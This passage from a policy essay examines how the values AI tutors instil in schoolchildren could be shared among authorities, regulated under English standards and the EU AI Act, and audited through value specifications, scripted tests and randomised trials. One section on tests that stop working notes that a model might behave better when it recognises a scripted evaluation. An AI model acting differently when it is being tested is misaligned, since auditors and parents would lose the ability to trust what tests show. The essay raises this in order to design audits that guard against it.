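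China's new politics textbooks changed what students believed, so these rules could matter a good deal if approved tutors became part of compulsory courses. The rules fail Gutmann's standard of nonrepression because a tutor can't give a pupil the best case for a different political system. Parents who think it should can't vote for a party that would change the rule. The rules would also fail the European Court's requirement that teaching be objective, critical and pluralistic. The same process puts both honesty and loyalty to the socialist system on the list, so a pupil may reasonably wonder whether the reasons she hears for honesty are as selective as those she hears for loyalty.

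### Sharing the authority

If no party may decide alone, they need a way to divide the decisions. One workable arrangement starts with a short list of shared values that every school tutor may teach openly. An elected body would adopt the list after hearing from parents and teachers. The list would contain little more than the rules any group needs, such as not lying, cheating or bullying, and the care with evidence that schoolwork requires. Families could accept these values for religious or practical reasons, and the tutor wouldn't need to say which reasons are right.

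The company would build the tutor to fit the core values but would have no right to add others. If its general model had another value, such as a ban on white lies, the company would have to tell schools and, where possible, let them adjust it.

Schools and districts could make additions. A Catholic school might want its tutor to draw examples from the lives of the saints, and a town short of water might want pupils to care about saving it. Gutmann's limits should still apply, so the Catholic school's tutor would have to explain fairly what Protestants and atheists think. Whether families had a choice also matters. The judges in *Kjeldsen* noted that Danish parents who disliked the state schools could use subsidised private ones. A district whose school is the only one within thirty miles should add much less than a school that parents picked for its religious character.

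A danger of local control is that a local majority can be as overbearing as a national one. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one church, a family that doesn't may need the national core to protect it.

Before the school year starts, parents would get a page listing what the tutor tries to teach, with a few real exchanges, including what it says to a child who asks it to write her essay. They would learn more from this than from a long policy document. The page would also list the announced discussions from which they could withdraw their children. Montgomery County's experience suggests that some schools would face many withdrawals. If half the parents in a school withdraw their children from a discussion, that is a fairly good sign that it didn't belong in the core.

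The learner's say would grow with age and understanding. One model is the English case *Gillick* (1985), in which the House of Lords decided that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. At eight, a child could ask why the tutor praises second attempts and get a straight answer. At twelve, she could see the list of its aims and turn down a discussion. At sixteen, she could decide whether it should try to make her more persistent, but she still couldn't have it write her coursework.

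These arrangements would cover only tutors that schools choose. When a pupil uses a general chatbot at home, the school board has no say, and the company's defaults and any settings her parents have chosen mostly determine which values it teaches. Governments can set a legal minimum for such products, such as a ban on manipulative design, but a democratic government would be wary of requiring every chatbot in the country to promote a list of virtues.

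Parents and learners will also conflict, and notice makes this more likely. Suppose a fifteen-year-old from a devout family asks her school's tutor how other people have left their religion. Under the arrangement above, the tutor would answer accurately without encouraging her to leave or stay, and might ask whether there is an adult she could talk to. Her parents are entitled to know that the tutor answers such questions this way, but not that she asked one. A parent may reasonably read an eight-year-old's chats, but a fifteen-year-old who expects her parents to read everything will take the question to a chatbot the school doesn't know about.

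## How the shaping could be limited and audited

A town can vote that its schools' AI tutor should argue for honesty but not for or against patriotism, but the vote means little unless people can check what the tutor tells pupils. Rules for AI in schools in England and the European Union already make some of this checking possible.

### England's product standards

The Department for Education published standards for generative AI products in January 2025. A year later it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are non-binding guidance for suppliers, but they overlap with duties suppliers already have under data protection, equality and online safety law.

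The most detailed rules cover how a tutor gives answers. By default, a tutor should not give a final answer or a full worked solution. It should start with a hint or a partial step, ask the pupil to try something or explain what she understands so far, and show the whole solution only after a "genuine" attempt. Switching from coaching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take the pupil some extra effort or require her teacher's approval. ChatGPT's study mode probably doesn't meet this requirement, because students can switch it off mid-conversation.

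Suppliers should also log what pupils type and what the tutor replies. Teachers should get reports on how long each pupil uses the tutor, how often she asks it to think for her, and how much of that thinking it does. The reports should also show how personal her conversations are, without revealing what she said. If the twelve-year-old asked for a finished essay, the reports would show her teacher a sign of it.

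The department expects suppliers to publish a "child-development impact plan" explaining how they expect their tutor to affect children, how they will measure those effects and when they will review them. The department wants these plans to prevent long-term harm such as "cognitive deskilling", but a company could use the same format to state that it hopes to make pupils more honest.

The section on manipulation prohibits flattery, misleading pupils, unjustified confidence, pressure to conform, threats, and using guilt or fear to motivate. A tutor may promise a completion badge but may not link a reward to a pupil's personal worth or social status. Suppliers may not design conversations to keep children online for engagement or revenue.

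These rules may restrict character teaching more than the department intended. The Jubilee Centre counts uneasiness about deceiving people as part of honesty, and Hand relies on children's dislike of guilt to help keep them from stealing. A tutor that set out to produce either feeling would seem to break the rule on guilt. It could presumably still tell the girl that her teacher would believe something untrue. She might well feel guilty, but the tutor would be relying on a true and relevant reason.

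Read literally, the section goes further, because the department tells suppliers to avoid "manipulative or persuasive strategies", which would rule out a tutor arguing for honesty. All the department's examples involve tricks or pressure, so it probably didn't mean to ban argument, but a supplier can't be sure. According to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, the department and the University of Oxford are collecting imagined scenarios to show what the standards mean in practice. It would be useful to include one in which a tutor gives a pupil good reasons not to cheat.

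For now, suppliers can judge their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, published a table of how it met each standard. Two of its executives had worked with the department on the standards, so it may have had a head start. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new sections.

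Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department opened a consultation in November 2026 on a product certification scheme it would run itself, and that participation may become a legal requirement if few companies volunteer. The scheme would cover AI tutors, and companies would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

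### The EU AI Act

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another clause covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, including children. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

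The ban covers techniques that have this effect as well as those that aim at it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone. So it could in principle cover incidental shaping. But because it requires significant harm, it is a poor tool against gradual influence. If a history tutor's choice of heroes made pupils a little more nationalistic over three years, a regulator would struggle to identify a decision any pupil made because of it, let alone a harmful one.

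The Act also requires makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs and make human oversight possible. In education, these systems include those for evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*). A tutor that marks a student's equations and uses the marks to choose the next problem seems to fit. One that only answers questions about the Crusades may not, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the category leaves out some AI systems used in education.

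A company can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the company must then document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify, so a tutor that builds a picture of each pupil's habits and weaknesses could not be exempt.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to education from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

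These duties could eventually matter for values, because the fundamental rights that companies must consider include freedom of thought and parents' right to have their convictions respected in education. The European Commission can also add new uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already on it. It must consider whether the people affected are vulnerable because of their age and how reversible the harm is. A tutor that aims to change children's character would be a reasonable candidate.

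### Rules about means

England and the EU restrict how a tutor may influence children and what harm it may cause, but they scarcely address which values it may promote. Suppose a tutor gave fair, calm arguments every week for saving money, eating less meat or going to church. It could meet the English standards if it avoided guilt and flattery, and if argument doesn't count as a "persuasive strategy". Its maker would have to state the pupils' ages and the subject it taught, but not that it encouraged any of these habits.

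The rules aren't neutral in effect either. The department presents "hints first" as a safeguard, but it favours independent effort. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises an article in which the education researcher Ben Williamson objects that a national standard for AI tutoring ignores the possibility that AI is a public problem "deserving of wider democratic deliberation". A safety certificate could make this worse if parents took it as approval of everything the tutor taught.

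### Writing down the aim

Auditors need a standard to check the tutor against, such as a value specification, which is a published statement of which values a tutor is meant to promote, by what means and within what limits. Unlike the principles that AI companies already publish, which mostly describe how a model should behave, a value specification names the change the designers want in the child, so that others can test whether it happens.

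Part of a specification for honesty might look like this:

| Entry | Honesty in schoolwork |
|---|---|
| Aim | Pupils say which work is theirs and which facts they guessed, even when the tutor is absent |
| Means | Arguments, questions, and praise whose purpose the tutor will explain |
| Limits | No use of guilt or of a pupil's private worries; the tutor drops the subject once she has heard the reasons and disagreed |
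| Open questions | Whether to lie to protect a friend; how much editing help is cheating where the school has no rule |
| Side effects to look for | Faked attempts, fear of admitting mistakes, informing on classmates |
| Stopping rule | The company removes these instructions if pupils who get them cheat more than other pupils |

The aim has to describe conduct, because if an entry said only "responsibility", a company could count obedience as success and nobody could show that it had failed. The stopping rule matters because a company that decides in advance which result would make it withdraw the teaching will find it harder to explain that result away later.

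A restrained tutor needs a specification too. The specification would state the aim as "none beyond the subject and the school's rules" and would mostly list side effects to look for, such as a craving for praise.

Designers can build some limits into the software. They can keep the instructions about honesty in a separate block that a school can delete, cap how often the tutor raises the subject each month, and stop it from using stored details about a pupil when it does. These limits are easier to check than a promise to be respectful.

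### Scripted pupils

Before release, auditors can script a set of conversations in which they play pupils, run each one many times and compare the tutor's replies with the specification. One pupil asks for a finished essay, another says her teacher allows it, and a third listens to the case for honesty and replies that she still disagrees. The last script tests whether the tutor then drops the subject.

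Pairs of scripts that differ in one detail can reveal steering that no single conversation would show. Auditors could send the tutor two versions of a weak essay, one praising convent life and the other praising getting rich, and check whether it is equally encouraging about both. They could also repeat the tests in every language pupils use, since DeepSeek-V3 reasoned differently about teachers' dilemmas in Chinese and English.

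Teachers who don't know which version they are reading could then score a sample of the replies, and another model could score the rest, provided that researchers check its scores against the teachers'. That model should come from a different company, since a model may miss leanings that it shares with the tutor. England is already building similar tests for teaching quality. According to the UK government's *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, hundreds of teachers are helping to write examples of classroom interactions, with clear scoring criteria, for national benchmarks. The teachers could add a few dozen scripts about cheating, praise and contested beliefs at little extra cost.

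Auditors need to run each script many times because a tutor can answer well nine times and badly the tenth. If they run a script n times without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean runs suggest a rate below 1%. If children have a million conversations of that kind in a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is practical with software but would not be with human actors.

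Auditors would have to rerun the scripts whenever the company changed the instructions or the underlying model. The English standards already tell suppliers to test new versions for safety before release.

### Real conversations

Real pupils do things that test writers don't anticipate, such as mixing languages, sulking, pasting in song lyrics or asking about a pet's death during a maths exercise. An audit therefore also needs a random sample of real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed.

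The sample would show how often the tutor raises a value. If the tutor mentions honesty as rarely as the chatbot in the eight-week study mentioned basic income, a trial that finds no effect is only weak evidence that the teaching doesn't work.

A review of real conversations could show whether a tutor brings up honesty more often with some pupils than others. It might do so with pupils who write in a nonstandard dialect, for instance, because it mistakes their work for copying. Scripted tests would catch this only if somebody had thought to check for it.

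But suppliers can't simply give researchers the logs they keep for schools. Under the English standards, suppliers should store only the personal information needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and use it for nothing else. Researchers who want to study values would need a separate legal basis, and in practice they should ask permission from parents and from any pupils old enough to give it.

### How many pupils a trial needs

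Only a comparison of pupils can show how the tutor affects them, since conversations just show how it behaves. Suppose researchers want to compare two versions of the tutor, which differ in how they would reply to the girl with the essay. One argues for honesty whenever cheating comes up, and the other states the school's rule and offers help. The researchers assign the versions at random for a school year. At the end of the year, people with no visible connection to the tutor visit each class and give a version of Hartshorne and May's self-marking test, in which pupils score their own vocabulary papers without knowing that someone has a copy of their original answers.

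The number of pupils an audit needs depends on how small an effect auditors want to detect. The Turkish curiosity programme, which had a whole year and trained teachers, produced an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, so auditors would be unwise to plan for an effect much larger than d = 0.1. If 30% of pupils normally changed an answer, an effect of that size would reduce that to about 25%.

The usual formula for the number of pupils per version is n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, at which a trial of two equally effective versions would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, at which the trial would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. With d = 0.1, each version needs about 1,570 pupils.

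That would be enough if pupils' scores were independent, but classmates share a teacher and influence one another. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.05 and each class has 25 pupils, the researchers need 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many pupils, or about 3,450 per version. That is 138 classes per version, or 276 in total.

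| Effect to detect | Pupils per version if independent | Pupils per version in classes of 25 | Classes per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 860 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,450 | 138 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 13,800 | 553 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of pupils a trial needs, which matters in practice because many pupils barely use their tutors. If the teaching moves the pupils who receive it by 0.1 but half the class never opens the software, the average effect is 0.05, and the trial needs 553 classes per version. The British trial of a mathematics tutor, with 165 pupils, could not have reliably detected an effect on honesty smaller than about 0.44, even if the pupils' results had been independent of one another.

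Researchers could avoid much of this cost by giving different versions to pupils in the same class, which is easy with software. But pupils talk to each other, so a boy whose tutor only states the rule may hear the case for honesty from the girl next to him, and the difference between the versions would shrink. Since a class's standards seem to matter a good deal for cheating, it is probably better to pay for the larger trial.

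One class from each of 276 schools would be enough to compare two versions of an AI tutor. A trial of this size is realistic. The UK government is spending £23 million to expand a programme in which more than 1,000 schools and colleges will test AI tools and other technology.

A null result would also be useful. With 138 classes per version and an estimated difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07. Both defenders of character teaching and worried parents would learn that a year of arguments had very little effect.

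This design would miss some effects. Both versions might overpraise pupils, and comparing them would not reveal it, so a third group should go without the tutor. Pupils in every group will also use general chatbots at home, which makes differences between the groups harder to detect. Researchers also have to choose their main outcome in advance. If they tested ten unrelated traits at the 5% level, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the versions had identical effects.

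### Who publishes the results

A company that runs this trial on its own product has a reason to hide a bad result. Outsiders should therefore register the plan before the trial starts, hold the data and publish whatever they find by an agreed date. The company could ask them to remove details that would identify a child or expose a security weakness, but it shouldn't be able to veto the report.

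The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten edtech platforms, similarly argues in evidence to the British Parliament that current checks rely too much on documents, which don't show whether a system is safe in real use. It wants independent audits of how systems behave. The Council of Europe's *Towards a European review framework for EdTech solutions* also calls for an independent, internationally recognized review framework.

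Auditors' independence depends partly on who pays them. If each company hires its own auditor, auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. A government is a reasonable choice to run this system when the audits are about safety, but a worse one when it chose the tutor's values itself, for example if a ministry wanted a patriotic tutor. In that case, universities or auditors from another country would be more credible.

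### Children's answers as data

An audit of values creates a privacy problem because it produces records of what children believe and whether they cheat. British and European data protection law gives special protection to information about religious, philosophical and political beliefs. Schools also have reason not to trust edtech companies with these records. Lucas notes that England proposed its certification scheme after the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found recurring gaps in compliance.

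An audit can avoid most privacy problems because it needs only averages, not a record of any one child. On the self-marking test, researchers can record how many answers were changed in each class and then destroy the papers. When they ask about beliefs, they can give each pupil only a few of the questions, so that nobody's full set of views is recorded.

Another technique, called randomised response, keeps even the researchers from knowing whether a pupil's "yes" is true. Each pupil secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she ticks "yes" regardless of the truth, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Suppose the question is whether she has ever handed in a chatbot's work as her own, and 65% tick "yes". About 50 percentage points come from pupils who tossed heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of pupils have done it. Some twelve-year-olds will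 ignore the coin, and the estimate is also noisier than one from direct questions. In this example, matching the precision of direct questions would take more than four times as many independent pupils.

These methods work less well for unintended effects. To learn whether a science tutor has weakened pupils' religious faith, researchers have to ask about faith, which many parents don't want. They could ask only families who agree, but those families may differ from the rest. The self-marking test also depends on a small deception. An ethics committee might allow it if parents knew the year would include a concealed test of behaviour and the researchers explained it to the pupils afterwards.

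### Tests that stop working

A tutor that passes every scripted test may still behave differently in other conversations. Training a model to have good character may not prevent this, because the training sometimes changes its behaviour only in situations like those it covered. For example, a tutor might give honest feedback on essays but still tell a pupil that her careless science project is excellent. A model might also behave better than usual when it recognises the style of a scripted test.

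Auditors can reduce the problem by writing new scripts for each audit, keeping them secret and basing them on real pupils' messages. The sample of real conversations is a further check. The randomised trial helps most because it measures the pupils themselves, so its results include the effects of every conversation they had, even those no auditor foresaw. None of these methods would reliably catch something that happens to one child in 50,000, so parents and pupils also need a way to complain.

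Relying on a measure can also spoil it. The American social scientist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more it distorts what it is supposed to track. If a school earned praise for its honesty score, teachers would soon tell pupils that the visitors with the vocabulary papers keep a copy. Cheating on that test would then fall because pupils had learned to spot the trap. A company whose certificate depended on the score could likewise have its tutor give pupils practice in situations like the test.

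The best protection is to attach no reward to the score. Auditors can use it to compare versions of a tutor, but not to rank schools or grade pupils. They can also change the test each time and include a situation unlike schoolwork, such as a coin left in a puzzle box. This protection is incomplete because a company will still want a good result if schools read the report before they buy a tutor.

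### Slow effects and fast updates

Some of the effects that matter most may take years to appear. The Turkish researchers returned to their pupils after about three years, and Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students well after they had left school. But a company may replace the model behind its tutor several times in one school year. By the time researchers learned how the 2027 version had affected twelve-year-olds, nobody would be using it, and the company could sincerely say that the finding no longer applied.

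Freezing one version for a long trial would solve this, but pupils in the trial would miss improvements, including safety fixes. It would be better to hold the value specification constant and let the model change. The trial would then test a policy of arguing for honesty, carried out by whatever model the company used that year. This is closer to what a school board needs to know, since it votes on the policy. Researchers would have to record which version each pupil had and when, so that they could check whether a particular update had done harm.

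Companies could also introduce character teaching gradually, starting with a few dozen schools for a year or two. An early mistake would then affect fewer children, and the schools still waiting would provide a comparison group. A trial that short can't reveal an effect that takes ten years to appear. Withdrawing a faulty update, which a company can do overnight, also doesn't let former students repeat their school years. The harder a trait would be to undo, the stronger the evidence should be before a tutor tries to teach it.
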